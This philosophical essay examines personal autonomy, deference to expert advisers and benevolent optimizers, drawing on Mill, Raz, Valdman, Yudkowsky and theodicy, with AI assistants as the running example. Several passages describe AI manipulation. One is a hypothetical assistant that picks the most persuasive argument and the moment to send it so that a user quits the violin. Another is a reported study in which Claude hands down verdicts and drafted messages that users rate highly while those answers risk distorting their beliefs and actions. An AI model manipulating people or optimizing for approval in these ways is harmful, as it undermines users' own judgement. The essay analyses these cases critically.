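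The objection is right that no human being could be the sole author of their values, but autonomy may not require that. Enoch describes the ideal as being "part-author" of one's life, a phrase he takes from Joseph Raz, and stresses that autonomy comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes an ideal of autonomy that few people may reach from a basic kind that any plausible account must allow most adults to have.

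Quante suggests stopping the regress by treating people as autonomous by default and questioning their autonomy only when something specific gives us reason to doubt it. People ordinarily treat one another this way. Nobody asks Nina to prove that she came to love the violin in the right way, but if her friends learned that the assistant had spent a month mocking orchestras to her, they would have a reason to ask about her sudden change of heart. This approach sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts a person's autonomy, but we still need to know why the comedies are a reason for doubt and her mother's playing isn't.

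Three answers are common. Mele distinguishes influences that bypass a person's ability to assess her values from those that engage it. Christman asks whether she would accept the processes that formed her if she learned about them. Other philosophers focus on the manipulator, and think it matters that someone set out to give her these values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* evaluates views of this kind.

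The presence of a manipulator probably doesn't matter very much, though. Suppose lightning had struck Beth and given her the same values. No dean would be to blame, but her years of reflection would have just as little to do with how she now lives. It would also be strange if a recommender system that changed people's tastes by accident left them more autonomous than one designed to change their tastes.

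### A school, a jingle and a good argument

A three-year-old has little ability to reflect on her values, so her parents bypass very little when they teach her to share her toys. Without an upbringing she would never develop the ability. By fifteen she has it, so her school can either use it or bypass it. A teacher clearly uses it when he gives reasons and fairly marks essays in which she disagrees with him. Most upbringings also pass Christman's test, since few adults are troubled to learn that they value honesty because of stories their parents read to them.

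Indoctrination is a harder case for Christman's test. Lopez (2013) argues that indoctrination is at least as much about values and deliberation as about beliefs. A school that makes its pupils ashamed of doubting will produce adults who heartily approve when they learn how it formed them. Christman can answer that this shame inhibits self-reflection, so their approval doesn't count. But then his test, like Mele's, depends on whether the school left its pupils able to think about what it taught them.

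The two tests can give different results for advertising. A jingle that makes someone reach for a particular biscuit bypasses her judgement, but if she learns that she likes the biscuit because of the song, she probably won't mind and will keep eating it. It seems reasonable to side with her, because little is at stake. Advertisements that make a teenager hate her own body fail both tests, since she may be angry when she learns how they work. Her anger may not change how she feels about her body, which is a good reason to worry about such influences before they affect her.

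An AI that argues well appears to pass both tests. Suppose Nina asks her assistant whether to keep up the violin, and it accurately tells her how many hours she would need to practise and what else she could do with that time. She thinks it over and quits. The assistant engaged her judgement, and she would be happy to hear that good arguments changed her mind.

But the assistant could have given her equally accurate reasons to continue. Suppose it composed a thousand arguments, predicted how she would respond to each, and, on an evening when she was tired, sent the one most likely to make her quit. Enoch has a milder example, in which someone raises holidays with his partner only after a good dinner because he knows she is then more likely to agree. She can still think about what he tells her and refuse, but he has chosen the moment for its effect on her. The assistant does the same with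 far better information, much as the matchmaker did when it searched ten thousand ways for Clara to meet Tom.

Mele's test handles this case poorly, because Nina uses her own judgement on every argument the assistant sends. Christman's later test works better because it relies on an adequate description of how her values formed, which would have to include the 999 arguments she never saw. Many people would feel used if they read such a description.

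Either test can fail once a designer makes it part of the optimizer's objective. An optimizer built to get Nina to give up the violin, using only processes she would accept, can search for the most effective one. It might also change what she is willing to accept. If it first taught her that only results matter, she wouldn't mind finding out about the thousand arguments. The test works well when an outsider applies it to an assistant that wasn't optimized to pass it. Nina could protect herself a little by asking for the best case on the other side, or by deciding when to reopen the question, though a good enough predictor could take this into account too.

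If historical accounts of authenticity are right, a version of the impossibility claim holds, because an optimizer can give Beth the same values as Ann overnight but can't thereby make them Beth's own. That doesn't mean an optimizer must never change what people want. Beth might have wished for years that she cared more about philosophy, and gone to the brainwashers herself with a list of the values she wanted to keep. She would not then have resisted the change, so her new devotion to work would be hers by Christman's first test.

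In Mele's story, nobody asked Beth whether she wanted her values changed, and it is now too late to ask the old Beth. If a repentant dean offered to change her back, the new Beth would refuse because she loves her work. He could tell her everything, show her what she used to write about her life, and leave her to think about it. If he restored her old values while she slept, he would again be changing her values without her consent.

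## Self-government: living by a better-informed adviser

The dean could have left Beth's values alone and made her decisions for her, and she might have thanked him if he had done it well. Suppose that Ruth, a thirty-year-old pharmacist, has an adviser that cares about the same things she does and knows far more about how to achieve them. It tells her to retrain as a teacher, to marry Daniel, and to report a colleague who has been altering patients' records. She does all three because the adviser told her to, and she would have got all three decisions wrong on her own. Nobody has forced or deceived her, and her life is going well. If it still lacks anything, it lacks self-government, in the sense of making the main decisions in her own life.

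### Mill on choosing for oneself

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives three reasons not to live simply by custom. First, the experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misinterpreted it. Second, they may have interpreted it correctly, but the custom may suit people unlike you. Mill compares this to buying a coat, which won't fit a man unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he says a life is harder to fit than a coat. Third, even if a custom is sound and suits you, following it merely because it is the custom doesn't develop your distinctively human qualities.

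Ruth's adviser has broad experience, reads it well and tailors its advice to her, so only the last reason applies. Mill supports it by arguing that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's talent for imitation, while someone who chooses for himself needs observation, foresight and the firmness to stick to his decision. Mill concedes that a man who lets others choose might be guided onto a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

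Ruth could reply that she has plenty of other chances to exercise her judgement, since a teacher makes hundreds of decisions a day without the adviser. Mill also doesn't object to guidance itself. He thought it to the credit of the ordinary man that he can follow a wise person's lead "with his eyes open". If the adviser explains why teaching would suit Ruth and she comes to see that it would, most of Mill's objection no longer applies.

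But Mill also says in the same chapter that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his life is the best one "because it is his own mode". This reason has nothing to do with developing his faculties. Mill says very little to support it, but if it is true, Ruth would lose something by following advice better than her own judgement, even if her judgement were superb.

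### Raz on when to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when someone should follow another person's directives. His service conception of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would comply better with those reasons by treating their directives as binding than by working out for yourself what to do. Raz had mainly governments and courts in mind, but Ruth's adviser seems to qualify as an authority too.

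Treating a directive as binding is more than giving it some weight. Raz thinks it should replace your own weighing of the reasons it covers, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the adviser is right about 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions and Ruth about 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 32 per cent of the questions, and the adviser will be right about almost nine in ten of those. If Ruth goes with her own view whenever they disagree, she will be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she had no adviser.

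Raz does allow for clear mistakes, which are different from large ones. The total of a long sum may be out by thousands without anyone noticing until they add it up again. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, however small the error. Ruth can likewise reject advice to marry a man who died last year without thinking through the whole question of marriage.

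In a later article, *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz made explicit a second requirement, the independence condition. An authority is legitimate only in matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. So Ruth should perhaps decide some matters herself, even though the adviser would be more likely to get them right. Marriage looks like one, but Raz's condition includes no test for recognizing the others.

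### Putting a price on deciding

One could try to settle this by calculation. Let the stake of a decision be the difference in value between getting it right and getting it wrong, and suppose that deciding for herself is worth 5 units to Ruth, whatever the decision. With the same accuracies as before, she gets 0.95 times the stake on average if she defers, and 0.70 times the stake plus 5 if she decides alone. By this calculation, she should decide alone when the stake is below 20 units and defer when it is above 20, because the adviser's greater accuracy, worth 0.25 times the stake, is then worth more than 5.

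| Decision | Stake | Value if she defers | Value if she decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which film to watch | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 + 5 = 6.4 |
| Where to go on holiday | 20 | 19 | 14 + 5 = 19 |
| Whether to retrain | 100 | 95 | 70 + 5 = 75 |
| Whether to marry Daniel | 400 | 380 | 280 + 5 = 285 |

This result is close to the reverse of how most people want to live, since they are happy to let an app pick a film but would be appalled to let it pick a husband. It comes from assuming that choosing one's own film is worth as much as choosing one's own husband. If choosing Daniel herself is worth more than 100 units to Ruth, she should do so despite the greater risk of a mistake. If the value of deciding for herself is always a fixed fraction of the stake, she should always decide for herself when that fraction is more than a quarter and never when it is less, whatever the size of the stake. Raz's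 condition seems to require an estimate of this value for each area of life, and nobody has a good way of making one.

The calculation also treats Ruth's accuracy as fixed. Suppose that practice raises it to 85 per cent. By deciding alone, she then loses an average of only a tenth of the stake compared with deferring, and she should decide for herself for stakes up to 50. If years of deferring reduce her accuracy to 60 per cent, the threshold falls to about 14. Either habit therefore gives her more reason to continue it. Cosmos Institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* warns that people who habitually outsource their judgement gradually lose the capacity for independent thought. The Turkish students' exam results make this version of the crowding-out claim more credible, though a mathematics exam is very different from choosing a career.

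Ruth also needs some way to know the 95 per cent figure. C. Thi Nguyen describes the philosopher Elijah Millgram's worry that knowledge has split into so many specialities, each with its own style of argument, that even an expert in one field can't tell real experts from fake ones in another. Ruth can keep a record of how the adviser's predictions turn out. That will work for restaurants and, more slowly, for jobs, but she will probably marry only once or twice, which is too few times to test predictions about marriage.

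The most practical omission is that Ruth could ask the adviser for its information and reasons and then make up her own mind, instead of either obeying or ignoring it. If this made her right 90 per cent of the time, she would lose only a twentieth of the stake by deciding for herself, and the threshold would rise from 20 to 100. She would get most of the benefit of the adviser's knowledge and still make most of her own decisions. But she would have to understand the adviser's reasons, which may not be possible if it knows far more than she does.

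### Outsourcing a whole life

All of this assumes that deciding for oneself is worth something. In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), the philosopher Mikhail Valdman denies that managing one's own life has any intrinsic value, that is, any value apart from what it leads to. With Ruth as the client, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People already hand over many decisions to others who will make them better. A saver who lets a fund manager choose her shares doesn't think she is missing out on part of her life.
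2. Imagine a firm that does the same for everything. It finds out what Ruth values most deeply and makes the decisions about her career, home and marriage accordingly. It is honest, and more competent than she is.
3. Most of the usual reasons for running one's own life no longer apply. Ruth is not the best judge of what would suit her, and she doesn't have to guard against the firm's greed or stupidity.
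4. If running her life were also good in itself, Ruth would still lose something by hiring the firm, and we should be able to say what it is.
5. The obvious candidates turn out either to be available to the firm's clients too or not to be worth much. So we have no good reason to think that running one's own life is valuable in itself.

One article argues that "our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others" doesn't show that autonomy has value apart from well-being. It rejects several explanations of what people would lose by delegating. They may want their lives to be unique, but it isn't clear that they should, or what that would mean. They may want to feel that they are living their own lives, but someone who lives by another person's choices can feel that too. They may want to exercise their reason, but even a slave can do that, because reasoning is a mental activity that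 doesn't require real options.

The point about the slave is less convincing than the others. A spectator at a chess match can work out what she would play at every move, and she exercises her reason as much as the players do, but she isn't playing. Some of the faculties on Mill's list, such as the firmness to stick to a decision, can be exercised only after making one. Ruth is in the spectator's position if she spends an evening working out whether she would retrain, knowing that the firm will decide in the morning. Valdman could fairly ask why it matters that she doesn't make the decision herself, and it is hard to answer without repeating that it is her life.

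Big Think's *Why You Don’t Have to Be Rational to Run Your Own Life* more or less accepts this. It proposes that defenders of autonomy stop claiming that free people make good decisions and instead say that the process of deciding is what matters, whatever its quality. That protects autonomy from the evidence that people choose badly, but it makes the value of autonomy look mysterious. Few people would say that the quality of a decision about chemotherapy is irrelevant.

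A better test may be to compare two lives that turned out the same. Suppose Naomi also becomes a teacher and marries a man just like Daniel, but makes these decisions herself, and she is just as happy as Ruth. Many people will think Naomi's life is a little better. Valdman can answer that they are imagining Ruth as timid, or suspecting that the firm will one day let her down, as any real firm might. Such thoughts are hard to set aside, but when we seriously try, the difference between the two lives does seem to get smaller, and to some people it will seem to vanish.

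Daniel might see it differently. If he learned that Ruth had married him on a firm's instructions, he could reasonably feel that he didn't have what he thought he had, since he wanted her to choose him for her own reasons. Who decides matters here because the decision is part of another good, love, and not because managing one's life is good in itself. Valdman can accept that, but it still gives Ruth a reason to make this decision herself, and that reason doesn't apply to her pension. It also fits Raz's independence condition rather well. The firm could introduce her to Daniel and let the two of them decide whether to marry.

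So Valdman's argument seems strong for the administrative side of life, which most people would gladly give up, and weaker for the few decisions that somebody wants a particular person to make. Because Ruth hired the firm herself, the argument also leaves open whether others may impose good decisions on people who don't want them, as Sarah Conly argues they sometimes may.

### Hiring the adviser once

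Ruth's arrangement with the adviser matters too. She might sign a contract at thirty to do whatever it says from then on, or she might ask for its advice each time and, so far, have always taken it. Her decisions, and so her rate of mistakes, could be the same either way.

Michael Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* offers a way to describe the difference, using Thomas Hill's (1973) example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and is proud to serve him. Garnett stipulates that nobody coerces her and that she isn't just making the best of bad options. She is hard to fault on tests of authenticity that look at how a person's desires fit together or how she came by them, because her deference may belong to her deepest self. Knutzen (2020) reports in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* that philosophers disagree about whether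 she is autonomous. Some think she is because she chose her subservience freely, while others think autonomy also requires an independent mind.

Garnett thinks that both sides are partly right. A wife's choice to defer to her husband may be fully autonomous, but the life she has chosen contains less autonomy than other lives because he rules it. For Garnett, to defer is to treat another person's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are, which differs from deferring to experts. Ruth follows the adviser because its advice is good evidence of what would be best for her. If it told her to move to Leeds because it would like her to live there, she would have no reason to go. By Garnett's standard nobody rules her, but that could change if, after ten years of following the adviser, she no longer asks whether it has a reason for what it says.

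The contract makes that change more likely. It also binds Ruth at fifty to a choice she made at thirty. If she consults the adviser each time, she has regular chances to catch one of Raz's clear mistakes, or to notice that it is still planning for children she no longer wants. She could compromise by reviewing the whole arrangement once a year, but she would then have to assess the adviser using judgment she had hardly exercised since the last review.

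In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that the law should not enforce an agreement by which someone permanently sells himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Relying on an adviser that Ruth can dismiss at any time is far from slavery, but it would be wise to check now and then that she could actually manage without it.

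### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

When Ruth reported her colleague, she relied on the adviser for a moral judgement, which many philosophers find more troubling than relying on it to choose a career. Alison Hills thinks normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, though she allows for exceptions. Ruth correctly believed that she ought to report him, but she didn't understand why. Without the adviser's help in the next case, she might not have known what to do.

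According to Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, David Enoch takes nearly the opposite view. On his view, if you have good reason to think that someone else is more likely to get a moral question right, refusing to defer to them exposes other people to an unnecessary risk of being wronged. Ruth's colleague was altering patients' records. If she had insisted on working the matter out for herself, she would have gained the 5 units, but a mistake would have harmed the patients. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out a much larger version of the same argument, in which algorithms might weigh the interests of future generations so much better than people do that self-direction would count for little. This version is harder to accept because it depends on an algorithm that is reliable about trillions of people who don't exist yet.

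Knutzen takes a middle position based on the difference between forming a belief and keeping it. If someone tells you how far Arctic foxes range, nobody minds if you still believe it twenty years later only because they told you. But something has gone wrong if, after twenty years, someone's word is still your only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction. Knutzen thinks this is because people expect a mature adult to take ownership of her moral beliefs. So there is a standing presumption against moral deference, which an emergency or someone else's superior judgement can override.

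Several qualifications make this less demanding than it sounds. If a question isn't urgent, a person can suspend judgement and think further instead of deferring. The demand applies only if she is capable of the reflection, and she may sometimes have more important things to do. Where a belief came from matters much less. Knutzen imagines waking in the night with the belief that eating meat is wrong, for no reason, and then finding good reasons for it. Once he has those reasons, it doesn't matter how the belief arose.

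If that is right, Ruth did nothing wrong by reporting her colleague when she did, but she still has some thinking to do. The adviser can help by giving her its reasons, or by asking what she would have wanted if the records had been her own. Jonathan Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself*, points out that on any subject, working something out yourself will almost never be the best available way to reach the answer, so its value must come from something else. For moral questions, that is most likely understanding, which a person can gain even with a great deal of help, as the example of the student with the formula showed.

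A more basic difficulty is that Ruth can check moral advice only against her own moral judgement, which she doubts. She can check career advice against what happens, but an adviser with a fine record on careers might still have terrible moral judgement. Knutzen sets aside this kind of explanation for the unease about moral deference, but it may be the most important one for someone deciding whether to trust a machine.

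### What people hand over to Claude

Ruth's adviser is imaginary, but many people ask an AI assistant what to do about their jobs and marriages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for signs that this was going badly. The paper lists Sharma, who led the project, as an Anthropic researcher, so the company was in effect studying its own product.

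The researchers define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions are out of line with those values. If she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant might disempower her by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, by pressing her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really think so, or by drafting a public comment that misstates her position, which she then sends. On this definition, neither deference nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still see the world accurately and act on her values.

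The researchers could seldom tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of disempowerment. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and those for mild and moderate cases are approximate.

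| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at a hundred million conversations a day, there would be about 76,000 involving beliefs alone. Moderate or severe cases made up roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and less than 1 per cent of conversations about software.

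Claude rarely seems to have pushed people into anything. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, or what to text back, and Claude told them. It labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and wrote complete messages for users to send, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait first. In about 1 in 3,900 conversations, users treated Claude as an absolute authority, and some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. These users are much closer to Garnett's Deferential Wife than to someone consulting an expert.

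Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. They found signs of people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted to a lover or relative and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". This may be a complaint about authorship, but many of these messages also led to rejection or a quarrel, and we don't hear from people whose drafted messages went well.

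In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs. They stayed above average when users had come to hold false beliefs, presumably because the users didn't know those beliefs were false. An assistant that simply maximized approval would therefore have reason to give verdicts and scripts to anyone who asked.

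Anthropic's actual training seems less extreme. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 make up 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the answers rated highest by a model that Anthropic trained to represent human preferences. Disempowering answers were about as common among these as among the rest, so the model did not discourage such answers or reward them much.

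The study has serious limits. It covers only one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who gradually handed over control of her life across hundreds of chats. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether Claude, its users, or their willingness to confide in it had changed.

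The main limitation for Ruth's case is that nobody checked whether Claude's advice was good. The scale rates the potential for distorted actions as severe when a user outsources many decisions in different areas of life. Ruth does this, so she would get that rating however well her adviser served her. Other evidence suggests that real assistants fall well short of hers. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Luettgau and others in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

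## Planned help: the $250 gift and the benevolent creator

Ruth can ignore her adviser. But a helper that predicts people well enough doesn't need to advise them. It can let them do what they were going to do anyway and then adjust the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, described such a helper in his blog post *Free to Optimize* (2009).

In his example about a baker called Maya, an AI studies her mind and surroundings and forecasts that she will make $999,750 if left alone. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves. She then works exactly as she would have without the gift and ends up with $1,000,000.

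### How much of the million is Maya's?

Yudkowsky presents two opposing views of the gift, which we can assign to Maya's accountant and sister. The accountant says that Maya made 99.975 per cent of the money and the AI contributed the rest. The sister says that if Maya had done nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given her the whole million, so her attempt to steer her own future was an illusion.

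The table compares the AI's policy with three others. It assumes that Maya makes nothing if she doesn't work, and that the AI's forecasts are correct.

| Policy | Total if she works | Total if she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| A fixed $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| A top-up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
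| A flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The last column measures counterfactual dependence, or how much the outcome would have changed if Maya had acted differently. Under the top-up it is zero, even though the AI gives her only $250. The flat gift is 4,000 times as large, but every dollar she earns still adds a dollar to her total. Her sister therefore accepts the odd-sounding conclusion that the AI with the bigger gift interferes less with Maya's life.

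With the top-up, Maya's work affects how much she ends up with only if she can earn more than the target. If she could make $1.3 million, the AI would give her nothing and the last $300,000 would depend on her work. Governments face the same choice on a smaller scale. If a state tops up everyone's income to a fixed minimum, a part-time cleaner who earns a little less than the minimum is no better off than if she didn't work. If it pays everyone the same sum unconditionally, she keeps her earnings as well. Readers of *Free to Optimize* noticed the resemblance. One wanted fixed rules about who gets help instead of an official deciding how much each person deserves, and another proposed an unconditional income.

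Maya loses less under the top-up than it may seem. She still baked the bread and her customers still ate it. By Bradford's standard, making $999,750 is her achievement, because her own difficult work competently caused it. Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about blame in 1969. He imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it. Black never has to step in, because Jones decides to do it for his own reasons. Frankfurt thought Jones was responsible for the act even though he couldn't have avoided it.

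So Maya keeps her achievement but has no control over whether she ends up with a million dollars. How much that matters depends on what she wanted. If she needed the money for her daughter's operation, she should be delighted that it was never at risk. Yudkowsky agrees, and says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured it. He minds the top-up because he thinks people also want to make their own way in life, and that an AI can take this from them without their noticing.

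### Newcomb's problem

The accountant has a good reply to the table. The AI gave Maya $250 and left. If she had then stayed in bed, she would have had $250 instead of $1 million, so her work made as much difference as it would have under the fixed gift.

Whether he is right depends on the answer to Newcomb's problem, a question philosophers dispute that Nozick made famous in 1969. A predictor offers you two boxes. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that you would take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and it is almost never wrong. Some people take both boxes, because the contents are now settled and taking the open box as well can only add $1,000. Others take only the closed box, because nearly everyone who does so gets $1,000,000 and nearly everyone who takes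 both gets $1,000.

The accountant reasons like people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He holds the AI's gift fixed and asks what would have happened if Maya had behaved differently afterwards. Maya's sister reasons like people who take only the closed box. She thinks the AI's forecast would have been different if Maya had decided differently, so she concludes that idleness brings Maya a million.

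We can avoid the dispute by changing when the AI pays. Suppose it makes no forecast, waits until Maya has finished, and then makes up any shortfall. Even the accountant must then agree that her work made no difference to the total. An AI that forecasts correctly and pays in advance would leave her with the same amounts, whatever she was going to do. It would be strange if she controlled her fortune under one arrangement but not the other merely because one AI pays earlier. This seems to me a strong reason to side with her sister, at least about a helper willing to pay however much is needed.

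A forecaster that pays in advance can be wrong. Even if it is right 99 per cent of the time, Maya might stay in bed against its prediction and keep the $250. But she would then influence her future only when the AI is wrong, and being hard to predict doesn't give her control.

### The same gift for a different reason

Suppose an AI gives Maya the flat $1,000,000, and she works and ends up with $1,999,750. Her sister liked this policy. But suppose the AI chose it because it foresaw that exact total and wanted it. Her sister now objects, although the AI has done nothing different.

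Counterfactual dependence doesn't settle this case, because the description leaves open what the AI would have done if it had foreseen that Maya would be idle. It might have given her the full $1,999,750, in which case her work made no difference. Or it might have had only one million-dollar gift to give and a thousand bakers to choose from, and picked Maya because she was the one who would reach the total it wanted. If she had been going to stay in bed, it would have picked someone else and she would have had nothing, so all $1,999,750 depended on her work. If we hold the gift fixed, as the accountant does, her work added $999,750. In each version she receives the same money, does the same work, and ends up with a total that the AI chose for her.

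In the post, the accountant's side complains that this is a lot to ask of a helpful AI, which must attend to how people's lives go and what it does to them, and now also to how it makes its decisions. Yudkowsky's first answer is defiant: "My utility function is not up for grabs." His second is practical. An AI that wasn't aiming at a round million would be unlikely to have given Maya exactly $250, so how an AI decides usually shows in what it does.

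One of his readers suggested a better answer: people care about what the AI would have done in other cases. That seems no stranger than caring whether a friend would still visit you in hospital if it weren't near his gym. This explains what is wrong with the AI that would have paid Maya for staying in bed, since that AI was ready to cancel the effect of her choice. But by this standard, nothing is wrong with the AI that searched through a thousand bakers, and some people will still feel that Maya was acting out its plan.

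### The creator who foresaw everything

Philosophers of religion met this difficulty long before anyone worried about AI. If God is all-powerful and wholly good, it is hard to explain why he allows evil. A traditional answer is that people cause much of it by misusing their freedom, and that a world of free people who sometimes do wrong is better than a world of well-behaved puppets.

Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, asked why God had to choose between those two worlds. If a person can freely do the right thing on one occasion, it is logically possible to do so on every occasion. An omnipotent God could then have made people who always freely choose well. Mackie rejected the reply that freedom requires some wrong choices. He thought "freedom" would then have to mean randomness, and he couldn't see what would be valuable about choices that didn't come from a person's character.

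Mackie also asked why God doesn't leave people alone while they choose well and step in only when they begin to choose badly. This would work like the top-up, but with good behaviour instead of money. He thought that a good God who could step in but didn't would have to believe that even a wicked choice is worth having because it is freely made. Parents think something like this when they let a child waste her pocket money, but people don't think this about murder.

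Hick (1963), in *The Problem of Evil*, imagined a world in which God always steps in to prevent harm. A murderer's knife turns to paper, and a child who falls from a height floats to the ground. When a thief robs a bank of a million dollars, another million appears in the safe. Hick objected that there could be no science in such a world, because gravity would operate only some of the time. Nobody could be brave either, because there would be no danger, or generous, because nobody would be in need. He thought God meant the world as a place of "soul-making", where people become good by dealing with real difficulties.

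In later work, Hick made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is an impossibility claim. *God and the problem of evil* reports his view that God could not bring about people's spiritual growth by "divine fiat", because it requires their uncompelled responses. The second is a discount claim, which leaves open that ready-made virtue is possible but gives it less value. According to EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick*, he called it a value judgement that someone who has become good by meeting temptations and eventually mastering them is good in a richer and more valuable sense than someone created innocent or virtuous.

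The discount claim is hard to assess. Two nurses might be equally patient now, though Grace has been patient since early childhood, while Owen used to shout at people and took ten years to stop. We might admire Owen more for the effort, and he may understand bad-tempered patients better. But no parent would give a baby a foul temper so that he could enjoy overcoming it, and the people Owen shouted at would have preferred him to be born like Grace. As with sheer effort, the extra value may be real, but it seems too small to justify much suffering.

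Hick's argument about love is stronger. He says God wanted people who could respond freely to his love, and that creatures without freedom couldn't do this, however admirable they were otherwise. A God who produced that response directly would be in the same position as Tom after he drugged Clara's tea.

### What a creator can and can't arrange

Plantinga, in *The Free Will Defence* (1965), answered Mackie by distinguishing two things God might do. God might create free people and bring it about that they always do right, which Plantinga thinks is contradictory, because if God brings it about, they don't do it freely. Or God might create free people who happen always to do right, which is possible, but whether it happens is up to them.

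Plantinga then argues that even a God who knows in advance what each person would do might be unable to create free people who always behave well. Suppose God wants Smith to be free to do something wrong and to freely refrain. God can decide when and where Smith is born, how tall he is and who his parents are, and can leave him free. But if Smith, left free, would do the wrong thing, God can't get the Smith he wants, because preventing the act would take away Smith's freedom. *The Problem of Evil and Modern Philosophy I* puts the point in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. There may be many possible worlds in which free people always do right, but it doesn't follow that God could have made any of them actual.

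It could even be true that everyone God might have created would do wrong at least once if left free. Plantinga later called this transworld depravity. It sounds unlikely, but it only has to be possible to refute Mackie's claim that God and evil are logically incompatible.

Mackie later replied that an omnipotent God could hardly be bound by facts about people who didn't yet exist. Other critics have asked what, if Smith is never born, could make it true that he would have done a certain thing.

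The idea that God consults such facts goes back to Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit. Molina held that God knows everything that could happen and everything that will happen, and that between these he has "middle knowledge" of what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Suppose God knows that Smith would accept a bribe in the spring, when he is in debt, but refuse the same bribe in the autumn. God can't make Smith freely refuse in the spring, but he can arrange for the bribe to be offered in the autumn instead. Smith then refuses for his own reasons, and God gets what he planned without interfering with Smith's will.

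Molina's God is the closest parallel to the AI that chose Maya from a thousand bakers. Both get the result they want by choosing among free actions they foresee, so neither can use a person who would never cooperate. Clara's matchmaker worked the same way when it searched for a meeting that would succeed. If that was worse than searching for someone who would love Tom anyway, the same objection applies to the God who waits for the autumn. Smith may not mind, though, since he would probably rather be the man who refused.

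An AI would forecast what Smith will do from his past behaviour and the state of his brain, as a friend does with less information, so it wouldn't need Molina's metaphysics. It would need to forecast the choices only of people who exist, so the puzzle about the unborn doesn't arise. If choices have causes, such forecasts should be possible in principle, and many philosophers think choices can be both caused and free. Antony Flew used that view against the free-will defence, arguing that God could have arranged the laws of nature so that everyone always freely chose the right thing.

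Hick accepted that an action can be free and still flow predictably from a person's nature, but he denied that we could be free in relation to a God who had set up our natures to produce those actions. He compared us in that situation to a patient acting on a hypnotist's suggestions, who feels free but is carrying out someone else's will. Yudkowsky reaches much the same conclusion without the theology. He is bothered by an AI that looks over Maya's alternatives before she does and picks one, but not by physics determining her future, because her own decisions are part of the physics. So the objection to planned help doesn't depend on whether determinism is true.

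### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky's own solution begins with the law. He used to think that judges followed old decisions out of reverence for the past. He then learned another rationale, that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict what courts will do. On this view, a judge's job is to provide a predictable setting in which other people can improve their own lives. Gravity also provides such a setting. Nobody prays for an exception to gravity, because everyone knows there are none, so people have learned how it works and built aeroplanes that fly.

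He therefore suggests a powerful AI could give people a world that runs on better rules, and otherwise leave them alone. The rules would have to be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use. He claims only that any alternative should be at least as good, not that this is the best kind of help.

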